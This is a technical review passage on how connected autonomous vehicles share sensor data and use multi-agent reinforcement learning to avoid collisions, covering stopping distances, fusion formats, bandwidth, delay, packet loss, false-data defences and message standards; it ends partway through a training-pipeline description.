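# Collision avoidance among connected autonomous vehicles with shared sensing and reinforcement learning

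## Background on sensing range, shared sensing and reinforcement learning

A connected autonomous vehicle (CAV) is a self-driving vehicle that exchanges data by radio with other vehicles or roadside equipment. Its cameras, radar or LiDAR (laser ranging) cannot detect objects behind a wall, over the brow of a hill or beyond their range. Researchers are trying to overcome these limits by combining shared sensing with reinforcement learning. Nearby CAVs send each other what their sensors detect, and a neural network learns by trial and error, mostly in simulation, to drive on the pooled information without colliding.

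A junction with a blocked view is the usual test case. In *An End-to-End Collaborative Learning Approach for Connected Autonomous Vehicles in Occluded Scenarios*, Parada, Tian and colleagues (2024) simulated one where tall trees hide the crossing road and two CAVs drive among ordinary cars that transmit nothing. Suppose one CAV is approaching the junction while an ordinary car approaches on the crossing road, behind the trees. The CAV's LiDAR cannot detect that car until both are nearly at the junction, when it may be too late to stop. The other CAV, coming from a different direction, has a clear view of the crossing car. If it transmits what its LiDAR detects, the first CAV can slow down before its own LiDAR can detect the car.

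### Occlusion, radio and shared sensing

The trees in this example cause an occlusion, which means they block a sensor's view of a road user. Buildings, hills and other vehicles can do the same. Extending a LiDAR's range does not solve this problem, because its beams still cannot pass through a lorry. A vehicle that relies on its own viewpoint can therefore miss hidden hazards and react too late, as Hu, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving*, a survey of about 400 publications.

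In vehicle-to-vehicle communication (V2V), cars broadcast short messages directly to each other by radio. The wider term V2X also includes communication with roadside units, pedestrians' devices and networks. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *How Connected Vehicles Work* gives the range as about 300 m in every direction, including to equipped vehicles round a corner or behind a building. Parada and colleagues more cautiously limited their simulated cars to 70 m, which they considered realistic for current radio protocols.

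Range is of little use, though, if the messages leave out the car behind the trees. The simplest messages describe only their sender. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) describes a "basic safety message" that vehicles broadcast up to ten times a second, giving their heading, speed and location. Europe has a close equivalent, the cooperative awareness message. The crossing car at the blind junction has no radio, so it sends no such messages. The ego vehicle (the vehicle whose decisions are under discussion) would receive an accurate position for the other CAV, which may pose no danger to it, but nothing about the crossing car, which does.

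Shared sensing, also called cooperative, collaborative or collective perception, fills that gap by passing on what one vehicle's sensors perceive. In *The Role of Collective Perception and 5G NR-V2X Sidelink in Road Safety*, Todisco, Andreani and colleagues (2026) summarise the older messages as "I share who and where I am" and shared sensing as "I share what I see". The difference matters most for pedestrians and cyclists. Standard messages exist that they could broadcast about themselves, but Todisco and colleagues expect most of them to stay unconnected. A passing CAV can report them anyway. Shared sensing also depends less than the older messages do on how many vehicles carry the equipment, because one well-placed observer can report a whole street of cars without radios.

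The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI, 2023) has standardized such reports. A vehicle or roadside unit broadcasts a list of detected objects, which can include pedestrians and animals as well as cars. Each entry gives at least a detection time and a position, and optionally the object's speed, size and type. The sender can also describe the stretches of road that its sensors cover, so a receiver can work out which of them are empty. This is useful at a blind junction, where receiving no reports may mean either that the road is clear or that no equipped vehicle has a view of it. ETSI (2019) had earlier noted that when several vehicles report the same object, a receiver can combine the reports into a better estimate of its position and speed.

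Vehicles can share a finished list of detected objects, or they can send raw sensor data or partly processed features, which takes much more radio capacity. It is well established that sharing in any of these formats improves detection. *6G-Enabled Cooperative Connected and Automated Mobility* (2026) reviews results in which shared perception let vehicles detect objects far beyond the range of their own sensors and outside their field of view. These extra detections prevent a collision only if they arrive in time and the ego vehicle brakes for the right object.

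Cars on the road so far share little more than information about themselves. Todisco and colleagues report that more than two million vehicles sold in Europe have ITS-G5, a short-range radio derived from Wi-Fi, but they describe the deployment of cooperative systems there as still at an early stage.

### How far ahead a car needs to see

Some school physics shows what extra sight is worth. A car that has to stop first travels at full speed during its reaction time t, then brakes at a deceleration a. From a speed v, the distance it needs is

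d = v·t + v²/(2a)

A car with a reaction time of 0.5 s and a deceleration of 6 m/s², which is firm braking on a dry road, needs about 23 m to stop from 50 km/h (13.9 m/s). It travels about 7 m before the brakes engage and 16 m while braking. From 80 km/h, these distances are 11 m and 41 m, or about 52 m in total. Parada and colleagues gave their simulated cars a LiDAR range of 50 m and a top speed of 80 km/h. Under the assumptions here, a car at that top speed could not stop within its LiDAR range even on an open, empty road.

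Solving the same formula for v gives the highest speed from which a car can still stop within the distance it has in clear view:

v = −a·t + √(a²t² + 2a·d)

| Clear view ahead | Highest speed that still allows a stop |
|---|---|
| 10 m | 30 km/h |
| 20 m | 46 km/h |
| 40 m | 69 km/h |
| 50 m | 78 km/h |
| 70 m | 94 km/h |

Doubling the view from 20 m to 40 m raises the safe speed by only half, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. These figures assume a dry road. If the tyres can brake at only 4 m/s², as they might in the wet, stopping from 50 km/h takes 31 m instead of 23 m.

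Even a small excess over the speed limit in the table can lead to a serious impact. A car doing 50 km/h with 20 m of clear view is only 4 km/h over that limit, but it hits the obstacle at about 22 km/h. Braking removes the most speed per metre just before the car stops, so a little more warning can prevent the crash.

On January 23, 2026, in Santa Monica, California, a driverless Waymo car hit a child who came out from behind a tall SUV. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car detected the child at once and braked from about 17 mph (27 km/h) to under 6 mph (10 km/h) before contact. Braking at 6 m/s², a car moving at 6 mph needs only another 0.6 m to stop, which it would have gained by starting to brake less than a tenth of a second earlier. The real braking curve will have differed somewhat, but the order of magnitude should hold. A connected roadside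 camera or vehicle with a view behind the SUV could have supplied far more warning, had one been there.

Waymo also estimated, using its own model, that an attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph. That comparison assumes the same approach speed, so it doesn't address whether 17 mph was appropriate for the street. The opening summary of the investigation by NHTSA (2026) describes a street within two blocks of an elementary school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. Like a human driver, a car without shared sensing can slow down when it cannot see behind parked cars, so a fair test of shared sensing has to use a car that does this as the baseline.

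At a junction the hazard is also moving, which changes the distance at which a car must detect it. A car travelling at 50 km/h has to react when it is 23 m, or about 1.7 s, from the crossing point. Another car on course to hit it at the same speed is then also 23 m from that point. If the roads meet at right angles, the two cars are about 33 m apart in a straight line. This is well within a 50 m LiDAR range, so only the trees prevent detection. At 80 km/h each, the cars are 74 m apart when they have to react, which is beyond that range even without trees. It is also beyond the 70 m radio range that Parada and colleagues allowed, though a second CAV between the two could still detect one car and inform the other.

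Seeing farther can make a car safer or faster, but using the extra range for speed leaves less of it for safety. Suppose an ego vehicle with 20 m of clear view is travelling at 46 km/h, and data from another CAV extend its view to 40 m. If it holds its speed, it has an extra 20 m to allow for a wet patch or a slow reaction. If it accelerates to 69 km/h, it has no more margin than before and would carry more than twice the kinetic energy into any crash. A system that uses all of its extra range to drive faster may therefore shorten journeys without reducing collisions, so safety figures for shared sensing need to be reported together with vehicle speed.

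### Learning to drive from rewards

The stopping formula gives a limit, but a vehicle must still decide when to give way, when to go, and how much faster to drive when shared sensing lets it see more. Engineers can write rules for these decisions, such as slowing down whenever the time-to-collision (TTC) drops below a threshold. TTC is the time until two road users would collide if both kept their present speed and course. Parada and colleagues argue that a busy junction produces too many combinations of vehicles, speeds and arrival times for such rules to cover.

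Reinforcement learning replaces the hand-written rule with a trained one. At each time step, the learning system, or agent, receives an observation, chooses an action and then gets a numerical reward. The policy, here a neural network, is the rule that turns observations into actions. An episode is one complete run, from the starting position until the car arrives, crashes or runs out of time. Over many episodes, a training algorithm adjusts the network so that actions leading to a higher total reward become more likely.

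At the simulated junction, each CAV observes its own LiDAR data, the speed, size and lane of nearby vehicles, and the compressed LiDAR features that the other CAV sends. It can accelerate a little or a lot, slow down a little or a lot, or do nothing. The reward deducts 5 points for a collision and 0.01 for every time step, and adds 5 points for reaching the destination and a bonus for speed.

These weights set how a trained policy trades safety against time. A collision lowers the car's total reward by 10 points, combining the 5-point penalty with the 5 points it would have earned by arriving. Waiting a hundred steps lowers it by 1 point. Leaving the speed bonus aside, a policy trained on this reward will therefore accept up to a 10% risk of a crash to save a hundred steps, and the speed bonus encourages even more haste. Nobody would write this as a driving rule, but it follows from the weights.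 The reward, far more than the radio, determines how a trained policy uses its extra sensing range.

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) trains several such decision-makers in the same environment. This is harder than training one because each car learns while the others are learning too, so the behaviour it is adapting to keeps changing. At the junction, if one CAV has learnt to wait because the other tends to push ahead, and the other then becomes more cautious, both may end up waiting. The cars also have to settle on the same crossing order, though either order would be fine.

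A shared reward also makes it hard to tell which car's action caused a penalty. Parada and colleagues gave both CAVs a common reward, so when one brakes well and the other drives into a third car, both receive the same penalty. The number of possible joint actions also grows quickly with the number of cars. With five actions each, two cars have 25 combinations at every step and ten cars have nearly ten million. Finally, shared sensing gives each car more information about its surroundings, but still not all of it. Training usually eases these difficulties by using information about all the vehicles, which is available in a simulator. Each car can then run its learned policy by itself, using only what it observes or receives.

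### Collision rate and the questions that follow

The usual measure of success is the collision rate, the share of test episodes that end in a collision. At the junction with the trees, CAVs that learnt without sharing collided in about 10% of test episodes and averaged 41 km/h. CAVs that shared LiDAR features collided in about 2% and averaged 46 km/h. Parada and colleagues also trained a policy that received the exact position of every vehicle, including hidden ones. It drove faster still, at 48 km/h, but collided in about 5% of episodes. The results varied widely, so the gap between 2% and 5% may be noise, but better information did not guarantee fewer crashes.

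Part of the drop in collision rate from 10% to 2% may come from the change of reward, since the cars that did not share learnt from individual rewards and the sharing cars had a common one. Collision rate alone can also make timid driving look good, because a car that never enters the junction never crashes there. The sharing CAVs reached their destination in about 85% of episodes, and in roughly 13% they neither crashed nor arrived.

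A rate of 2% per episode does not translate into a risk on the road, because Parada and colleagues built their scenes to be dangerous. Real drivers do not meet a hidden car on a collision course at every junction.

The value of such results depends on three questions. The first is whether sharing overcomes limited sensing, so that vehicles with shared data avoid collisions that a careful vehicle on its own would not. The second is how researchers train and test these policies, and whether the tests separate the effect of sharing from the effects of the reward, the speed and the choice of scene. The third is whether the gains hold in real traffic, where messages arrive late or not at all and most vehicles share no data. Evidence on the third question is the thinnest. Hu and colleagues found that evaluation across the field remains concentrated in simulation, curated benchmarks and offline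 tests.

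## Choosing what vehicles share and coping with late, missing or false data

Shared data help a car only if they fit within the radio link's capacity, arrive soon enough and locate each object correctly. Engineers must first decide how much processing the sending car does before it transmits. That choice sets the size of the messages and affects how much harm a late or lost one can do.

### Raw data, features or object lists

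At the blind junction, the CAV with the clear view could share what it senses in three forms. In early fusion, it sends its raw LiDAR points, which the ego vehicle combines with its own before detecting objects. In intermediate fusion, it runs its points through the first layers of a neural network and sends the resulting feature map. This map is a grid of the road seen from above, and each cell holds between a few and a few hundred numbers that summarise what the LiDAR measured there. In late fusion, it detects the objects itself and sends a list of their positions, sizes, headings and speeds.

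More processing makes the message smaller but discards evidence. If a cyclist is riding behind a row of parked vans, two CAVs may each get only a few laser points from the bicycle through the gaps. If neither detector is confident enough to report a cyclist, late fusion has no detection to combine. The pooled raw points might be enough for a detection, and shared features would also keep some of the evidence.

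A car can use shared features only if its network can interpret them. Most published methods assume that every car runs the same network, which is unlikely among cars from different manufacturers. *HEAD* (Qu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) partly solves this problem by sharing the output of the network's last layers, which differs less between designs. Object lists need no such adaptation, but they don't always improve detection. When the sender and receiver in *HEAD*'s tests used different detectors, combining their object lists (late fusion) gave a higher average precision than a car on its own in one set of simulated towns (77.3 against 73.8) and a slightly lower one in another (75.6 against 77.7). Average precision runs from 0 to 100 and rises as a detector finds more of the real objects with fewer false alarms.

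### What each form costs in bandwidth

Parada and colleagues shared features in a grid of 128 × 128 cells with 4 numbers per cell. At 32 bits per number, each frame takes 2.1 million bits, and 20 frames a second take about 42 Mbps. They then applied Draco, a compression method for 3D data, which shrank the messages about 40-fold to roughly 1 Mbps. They put the raw point cloud, with 47,240 points per frame, at about 80 Mbps. That is some 85 bits per point, which suggests the raw data was not compressed. Before compression, the features take about half the bandwidth of the raw data, so most of the saving comes from Draco.

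Parada and colleagues compared these rates with limits of 2.0 Mbps for DSRC, a Wi-Fi-based radio like ITS-G5, and 7.2 Mbps for C-V2X, which comes from mobile-phone standards. Both limits come from *COOPERNAUT* (2022), which measured the highest rate that radios on moving vehicles could sustain with packet loss below 5%. Cars within range of each other share that capacity, so at 1 Mbps per car, two senders would fill the DSRC channel and six would nearly fill the C-V2X channel. The simulated junction had two CAVs, so it never ran into this limit.

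In a more recent test, *CooperScene*, Wu, Mo and colleagues (2026) drove three vehicles with commercial C-V2X radios past a roadside unit in real traffic. Their best transmission times imply a lower capacity, about 1.6 Mbps per link. One stream of Parada and colleagues' features would use about two-thirds of that.

*CooperDrive* (Qu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), released in April 2026 by researchers at Toyota InfoTech Labs, puts feature sharing at more than 660 Mbps and sends object lists at 0.09 Mbps instead. Its figure for feature sharing is far higher than the 1 Mbps because it describes much larger features before compression. It comes from the tests in *HEAD*, where the networks shared 256 numbers per cell, not 4. A grid of about 8,000 cells, sent ten times a second, needs about 655 Mbps with 256 numbers per cell and 10 Mbps with 4. Even if the 256-number version also compressed 40-fold,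 it would need 16 Mbps, more than twice what C-V2X can carry.

The large features are there to locate objects precisely. Parada and colleagues' network only chooses between five driving actions, which may explain why it can work with so few numbers per cell. A system that also has to draw an accurate box around every car may need more.

| Form of sharing | Data rate for one sender | What the receiver loses |
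|---|---|---|
| Early fusion (raw points) | about 80 Mbps (Parada and colleagues) | Nothing, if the link could carry it |
| Intermediate fusion (features) | 42 Mbps, or 1 Mbps compressed (Parada and colleagues); 660 Mbps with 256 numbers per cell (*HEAD*) | Fine detail, and any data from incompatible networks |
| Late fusion (object lists) | 0.09 Mbps (*HEAD*, *CooperDrive*) | Weak evidence that no single car turned into a detection |

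The Toyota researchers concede that feature sharing may be "slightly" more accurate, but their earlier results in *HEAD* show a larger gap. On V2V4Real, a set of recordings from two real vehicles, late fusion scored 40.4 points and the four large-feature methods scored between 43.0 and 51.0. Part of that gap may come from the setup, since the late-fusion cars sent only detections with a confidence score of at least 0.75 to avoid reporting objects that were not there. A lower threshold would have let through more real objects along with some false ones.

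Object lists can be smaller still. In *From Features to Reference Points* (2025), cars share only the position, speed and size of about ten objects per frame, which averages 3 kilobytes a second (0.024 Mbps). Object lists are the safer default for today's radios, but compressed features are an option where few cars transmit and all of them run compatible neural networks.

### Moving received data into the ego vehicle's coordinates

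A sender measures positions relative to itself, so "20 m ahead and 3 m to the left" means nothing to the ego vehicle until it knows where the sender was and which way it was pointing. Position and heading together make up a vehicle's pose. If the sender is at position p_S with heading θ_S and reports an object at q, the object's place on a common map is

w = p_S + R(θ_S)·q

where R(θ) stands for a rotation through the angle θ. The ego vehicle, at position p_E with heading θ_E, then works out where the object is relative to itself:

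e = R(−θ_E)·(w − p_E)

In Qu and colleagues' system, cars convert their detections to map coordinates before sending them, so the receiver doesn't need a separate conversion for each sender.

An error in either car's estimated pose makes the receiver misplace the objects the sender reports. If the sender's position is off by 2 m, everything it reports shifts by 2 m. A heading error rotates the reported objects around the sender, so the shift grows with distance. A one-degree error moves an object 50 m away by about 0.9 m. Mohammadisarab, Sepulcre and colleagues (2026), in *How the Fusion of Onboard Sensors and V2X Data can Improve*, assume a typical satellite-positioning error of 2 m. Two independent errors of that size, one from each car, combine to about 2.8 m, which is most of a lane's width and enough to make an oncoming car appear to be in the wrong lane.

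Cars can correct their estimated position and heading by matching LiDAR detections to a stored map. In *CooperDrive*, Qu and colleagues trained a network to detect fixed edges such as kerbs and walls, ignoring areas with moving vehicles, and then aligned those edges with the map. In a test on recorded drives with artificial noise, this cut the average position error from 2.26 m to 0.52 m and the heading error from 4.5° to 0.7°. For an object 50 m from the sender, the heading correction alone reduces the shift in its reported position from 3.9 m to about 0.6 m. With the heaviest noise, errors of 2.1 m and 2.8° remained, so a car with very poor satellite reception could still send the others wrong positions.

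Public datasets tend to hide pose error. Wu and colleagues aligned their vehicles' recordings to within centimetres after the drive, by searching each recording for the moment when the car's LiDAR view overlapped most with the roadside unit's, which a car cannot do while driving. Tests that add pose noise are more informative. *Assemble the Puzzle* (2025) describes a system that sends only the most useful features and estimates the cars' relative poses from the shared data. With pose errors of up to 1 m and 1°, the system scored 65.7 points, against 61.4 for an earlier method designed to tolerate such errors.

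Once the positions are on the same map, the ego vehicle has to decide which reports describe the same object. The usual approach groups reports that lie close together and averages each group, giving more weight to the more certain reports. This averaging can overstate certainty, because two cars' reports may rest partly on the same measurements. Mohammadisarab and colleagues therefore used covariance intersection, a method that avoids this overstatement even when the overlap is unknown. If the reported positions differ too much, the grouping fails and one real car appears as two. The extra car, called a ghost vehicle, may appear in the ego vehicle's path and make it brake unnecessarily.

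Mohammadisarab and colleagues simulated a highway on which half the vehicles were CAVs and measured the percentage of other vehicles that the ego vehicle located to within 5 m of their true positions. Using only its own sensors, it located about 71% of those within 50 m, because other vehicles blocked its view of the rest. Error-free sharing raised this to about 98% at every distance. With very noisy sensors, the figures fell to 50% without sharing and about 75% with it. Adding satellite-positioning errors lowered the result by only about three more percentage points. However, the 5 m tolerance is wider than a lane, so this small drop doesn't show that a car could tell whether an oncoming vehicle is in its lane.

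### What delay costs

Qu and colleagues' system took 89 ms on average to get from sensing to a driving plan, including radio transmission. A car at 80 km/h travels 2.0 m in that time. Only part of that distance is due to radio transmission, because a car without sharing also needs time to detect objects and plan.

The ego vehicle can correct for most of the delay in reports about an object it already knows about. If a report includes a detection time and a speed, the receiver can move the object forward to where it should be now. The remaining error comes from any change in speed since the detection and equals half the acceleration times the square of the delay. If the other car has been braking at 6 m/s², the error is about 2 cm after 89 ms, 27 cm after 300 ms and 3 m after one second. A delay of one or two tenths of a second therefore adds much less error than a poor satellite fix.

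The ego vehicle can't correct for delay when an object is new, because it doesn't yet know that the object exists, so the whole delay adds to its reaction time. Cars that send ten messages a second may also take up to 100 ms to report a new object, and the trackers in Mohammadisarab and colleagues' simulation needed a second measurement, another 100 ms later, before they reported it. Together with the 89 ms delay, these waits could add about 6.4 m at 80 km/h to the 52 m that the car needs to stop.

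Old feature maps show a car where it used to be, and they are harder to correct because a cell usually carries no explicit speed. In Wu and colleagues' tests, every feature-sharing method needed more than 100 ms to send one frame over the real radio link. The quickest took 298 ms with one partner, and the heaviest, V2VNet, took over a minute. Assuming an unlimited network and three partners, V2VNet scored 81 points on the easiest detection test. Over the measured link it scored 32, below the 34 to 38 points that single vehicles scored with a standard detector. Adding partners made it worse, because each one put more data on the same congested channel.

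Sending far less data solves most of the delay problem. *Assemble the Puzzle* reports 45 ms from LiDAR capture to the combined detection at 1.6 Mbps per link, during which a car at 80 km/h travels about 1 m. Other methods try to tolerate the delay, and *CoST* (2025) tests one with lags of up to 500 ms. Most of this work measures only detection accuracy. *When Autonomous Vehicle Meets V2X Cooperative Perception* (2025) instead tested complete systems on 32 simulated routes with late messages and pose errors, and found weaknesses in several key components.

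### Choosing what to send

When many cars transmit at once, their messages collide and some are lost. Aoki, Higuchi and Altintas (2020), in *Cooperative Perception with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Connected Vehicles*, modelled the chance p that a message arrives as

p = exp(−λs / γτ)

Here λ is the number of cars transmitting within interference range, s is the average message size, γ is the channel's data rate and τ is the time between messages. With γ set to 6 Mbps and τ to 0.1 s, 26% of messages arrive if 100 cars each send 1,000-byte messages. If the cars halve their messages to 500 bytes, 51% arrive, and the receivers get almost as much data in total from half the traffic.

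The total amount delivered peaks when the cars together offer 6 Mbps, though only 37% of messages arrive at that load. Sending more reduces the total delivered. For 90% of messages to arrive, the formula limits the combined load to about 0.6 Mbps, or seven cars sending Toyota's object lists. The formula is pessimistic because real radios listen for a free slot before they transmit, but it shows why cars in dense traffic need to limit even small messages.

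Aoki and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a network to decide when a car should share what it detects. Each car divided its field of view into 15 cells and recorded whether each was empty, occupied or hidden, and what other cars had already reported there. From this and the level of congestion, the network chose whether to transmit. It was rewarded for reporting an object the receiver had not detected itself, and penalized if other cars were reporting the same object, the receiver had detected it moments before, or the channel was busy. In simulation, up to 27% more packets arrived and detection improved by up to 12% compared with cars that always transmitted. This early work treats every undetected object alike, so reporting a parked car earns the same reward as reporting a car about to run a red light.

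*SRA-CP* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tried to account for danger when choosing what to share. Each car constantly broadcasts only a small map of the areas it can see. When a car finds a risky blind zone on its route, it looks for a neighbour whose map covers that zone and asks it for help. The neighbour then sends only the most important features, within a fixed data budget. If no neighbour can help, the car relies on its own sensors and may have to stop and look. Liu and colleagues cite their own earlier estimate that only about 0.1% of driving situations need shared sensing, so constantly sending everything wastes most of the channel's capacity.

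On simulated data, the risk-aware method scored 49.6 points for the riskiest objects while sending a fifth of the data needed to share everything, which scored 49.9. A method that chose features without considering risk scored 45.5 with the same amount of data, and a car using only its own sensors scored 35.8. Over all objects, the risk-aware method was no better than the other selective method (87.3 against 87.9), so the gain is limited to the objects it rates as risky.

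The ratings deserve some caution, because Liu and colleagues wrote the formula themselves and used it both to train the network and to decide which objects counted in the test. Half of the score comes from closeness, 30% from the difference in speed and 20% from nearness to a junction. As written, the speed part compares only the two vehicles' speeds, not their directions. A hidden car on course to hit the ego vehicle would therefore score zero on this part if both were travelling at the same speed, which is the danger at the blind junction. A score based on time-to-collision would avoid this. The method also needs a request and a reply before any data arrive, and the accuracy scores do not include that delay.

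Research on the standard messages is taking a similar approach. *Accuracy and relevance* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposed ranking objects by how valuable information about them is to receivers, and found that this prioritised them more accurately than the current European message rules.

### How far away a sender can usefully be

A longer radio range provides more information, but it also makes more cars compete for the channel. On a straight road, doubling the range roughly doubles λ in the formula above. Whether a longer range helps therefore depends partly on how much a driving policy gains from distant data.

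Dong, Chen and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Facilitating connected autonomous vehicle operations using space-weighted information fusion*, with one CAV that learnt when to change lanes among 20 to 50 human-driven cars on a simulated four-lane loop. They extended the range at which it received data and tracked its total reward. At all four traffic densities, extra range added little beyond about 270 m, where each added metre raised the reward a tenth as much as at 100 m. The reward levelled off sooner in the lightest and the heaviest traffic, because the CAV could already drive freely in light traffic and had few useful lane changes to make in heavy traffic.

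The 270 m figure is a poor guide to the range needed for collision avoidance. The reward was mostly for speed and progress, and the loop was only 500 m long, so at 270 m the CAV had data on more than half the track. Based on the 74 m worked out earlier for two cars approaching a crossing at 80 km/h, a shorter range may be enough, perhaps 100 or 150 m in towns with an allowance for delay and wet roads.

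Dong and colleagues also found that crashes increased at long ranges in an earlier design that added up the information from all vehicles without weighting it. Data from distant vehicles swamped the data about the car's immediate neighbours. Weighting each vehicle's data by the inverse of its distance fixed this. Anyone who feeds shared data to a policy should therefore check that it still responds to the nearest car when the input includes many distant ones.

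### Missing messages

If several cars report the same object, losing one message matters little. In Mohammadisarab and colleagues' simulation, an average of 3.4 CAVs detected each vehicle, and 2.8 of their reports got through. Packet loss made almost no difference at short and medium distances and reduced correct placements by about 8% at 500 m. If 60% of messages arrive and losses are independent, three cars reporting the same object get at least one message through 94% of the time, compared with 60% for one car.

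That protection depends on half the vehicles being CAVs. When few cars carry the equipment, only one of them may be able to see behind the trees. Aoki and colleagues' penalty for duplicate reports also removes some of this protection, so a system that limits messages should still allow a second report of any object on a collision course.

Researchers usually simulate packet loss by deleting packets at random. *Assemble the Puzzle* lost only 0.6 points of accuracy with 30% of its packets missing. *LR-V2X* (2026) tests losses of up to 90% on a network trained on complete data. Both tests drop each packet independently, but Wu and colleagues found that losses on real roads rise and fall as vehicles move and compete for the channel. A lorry between two cars, for example, could block every message for a second or more. A test with losses in bursts would be harder and more realistic. Parada and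 colleagues tested missing LiDAR points, which is a sensor fault rather than a radio fault.

A policy also has to handle lost messages. The car in the earlier example uses shared data to drive at 69 km/h instead of 46 km/h. If the messages stop, it has no current information about the last 20 m of its stopping distance, so it should slow towards 46 km/h as soon as the data go stale. Training should include such interruptions so that the policy learns to do this.

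### False data

A hacked or faulty car can hide a real object or report one that doesn't exist, which may cause emergency braking. When cars share object lists, adding or changing an entry is enough. Attackers can also forge LiDAR points or alter features to fool the receiving car's neural network. A digital signature can confirm which car sent a message, but not that its contents are true.

The main defence is to compare what different cars report. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) describes several such checks. CAD compares maps of the areas each car marks as occupied and flags contradictions. ROBOSAC combines data from different subsets of cars until it finds a group that agrees. MATE keeps a trust score for each car and updates it according to how well the objects that car reports match those reported by the others.

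All of these consistency checks need at least one other car with a view of the same place. They are therefore weakest where shared sensing is most useful, such as at the blind junction, where the ego vehicle cannot see the area itself and there may be no other car that can.

These checks can also exclude an honest car. *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (2026) demonstrates an attack that needs no hacking or radio equipment, only a physical object placed so that one honest car's sensor data conflicts with the other cars' data. The check then excludes that car, and the others lose warning of any hazard that only it could detect. A more sensitive check catches subtler false data but makes this attack easier. Ordinary pose errors cause the same problem, because data from a car with a bad satellite fix also conflicts with its neighbours' data.

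Most checks also assume that the ego vehicle's own data are correct. *All Vehicles Can Lie* (2026) drops that assumption because an attacker can aim false laser returns at the ego vehicle's LiDAR. Its method estimates how many cars are sending false data and how likely each car's data are to be trustworthy, then filters out data from the suspect cars.

Since no check is reliable, it helps to limit what a false message can do. The planner in *CooperDrive* gives more weight to the car's own sensors for anything in their view, and less to reports that are old, uncertain or from a less trusted source. It also never sets a higher speed limit with shared data than it would from the car's own sensors alone. Shared data can therefore slow the car but never speed it up, so an attacker gains nothing by falsely reporting that the road is clear. However, the car gives up the shorter journeys that sharing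 could bring, and a false report of an obstacle can still make it brake. A learned policy has no such speed limit unless an engineer adds one.

### Message standards and their status

ETSI's *Collective Perception Service* (2023) is still the current edition of the European standard for object reports. In November 2024, ETSI added *Collective Perception Service (CPS); Interoperability tests specification* (2024), for testing whether different suppliers' equipment works together.

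The American counterpart is J3224, *V2X Sensor-Sharing for Cooperative and Automated Driving* (2022), from the engineering standards body SAE International. It defines a sensor data sharing message for vehicles and roadside units. Researchers at the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) are using it to study how cameras at traffic lights could warn cars about hidden pedestrians. SAE International's *Cooperative Perception Concept of Operations* (2025) sets out who might share what and for which uses, but it is an information report, not a binding standard.

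According to GlobalAutoRegs' *SAE VRU Standards Development*, a companion to J3224 that covers detecting pedestrians and cyclists from the roadside had reached its final ballot, with publication planned for August 2026. SAE has put on hold a standard for messages from pedestrians' own devices, citing limited radio spectrum and slow adoption.

Mohammadisarab and colleagues explain that ETSI and SAE both chose object lists because raw data and features would strain the available spectrum. SAE's version includes every detected object, while ETSI's lets the sender omit some under set rules. Neither standard provides for the kind of features that Parada and colleagues' policy uses. Parada and colleagues designed their own message format and recommend that future work align it with the standards. Until then, a car running their policy could cooperate only with cars that run the same software, while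 a policy that takes object lists as input could use reports from any equipped vehicle.

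## Training a collision-avoidance policy on shared data

Shared data prevent a collision only if the ego vehicle's policy responds to them correctly. Researchers usually model the problem of learning such a policy as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). In this model, several agents act in the same environment, each chooses its own actions from an incomplete view, and all receive the same reward.

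### The learning problem at a blind junction

*An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) defines a Dec-POMDP by nine elements. The table applies them to the junction with the trees, where two CAVs drive among ordinary cars.

| Element | Meaning | At the blind junction |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | The decision-makers | The two CAVs; the ordinary cars are part of the environment |
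| States | Everything true of the scene at one moment | Position and speed of every vehicle, including the car behind the trees |
| Actions | The choices open to each agent | Five changes of speed |
| Transition function | The probability of each next state, given the current state and all agents' actions | Vehicle physics and the ordinary cars' behaviour |
| Reward function | One number per step for the whole team | Points for speed and arrival, deductions for collisions and time |
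| Observations | The data an agent can receive | LiDAR data, vehicle data and any messages |
| Observation function | The probability of each observation, given the new state and the actions | Sensor range, sensor noise and the trees |
| Horizon | The number of steps in an episode | 200 |
| Discount factor | How much a later reward counts compared with an immediate one | A number from 0 to 1 |

The best action can depend on earlier observations as well as the latest one. If the other CAV reported a crossing car a second ago and a lorry now blocks that CAV's view, the ego vehicle should still wait. A policy in a Dec-POMDP therefore maps an agent's whole history of observations and actions to its next action.

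This makes the number of possible policies enormous. Suppose each CAV observes only "clear" or "car coming" and an episode lasts three steps. Each CAV can then face seven observation histories and choose among five actions for each, which gives 5⁷ = 78,125 possible policies. The two CAVs together have about 6.1 billion. No computer can check every policy for a realistic episode, so researchers start with a neural network that drives badly and improve it in small steps.

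Shared sensing changes the ego vehicle's observation in this model from o₁, the data from its own sensors, to (o₁, m₂), where m₂ is a message computed from the other CAV's sensor data. The transition function stays the same because the message does not change the crossing car's speed or the road surface.

A simplified junction shows what the extra observation is worth. Suppose a hidden car is coming in a share q of episodes, and a CAV that goes without waiting always hits it. Waiting is always safe but takes 100 steps. Using Parada and colleagues' weights for collisions, arrival and time, and leaving out their speed bonus, the average scores are:

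- going without looking: 5 − 10q
- always waiting: 4
- going or waiting according to a reliable message: 5 − q

Sharing prevents collisions only where the policy would otherwise take the risk. If q is 5%, a CAV without messages scores best by going every time, and it crashes in 5% of episodes. Messages prevent all of those crashes. If q is 50%, a CAV without messages waits every time, so messages save time but prevent no crashes.

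If communication is free, instant and noiseless, the Dec-POMDP becomes a simpler problem with one pooled view, and Amato notes that sharing every observation is optimal. Real messages don't meet these conditions because they are late, compressed and sometimes lost. The result also concerns the best possible policy, which can ignore any message that doesn't help. Training may not find that policy, so extra data can make a trained car perform worse.

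### From laser points to a driving action

Parada and colleagues built their own training environment because existing ones offered several cooperating cars or realistic LiDAR, but not both. Theirs uses CARLA, an open-source driving simulator that models vehicle physics and sensors, and OpenCDA, a software framework for cooperative driving. The traffic simulator SUMO sets the ordinary cars' routes. The two scenes are the junction with the trees and a blind summit, where the top of a hill hides oncoming cars. Vehicle types and starting positions vary randomly between episodes.

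At each step, the system does the following:

1. Each CAV converts its LiDAR points to coordinates centred on itself and passes them through two convolutional layers, which produce the feature grid described earlier.
2. It compresses the grid and sends it to any CAV within 70 m.
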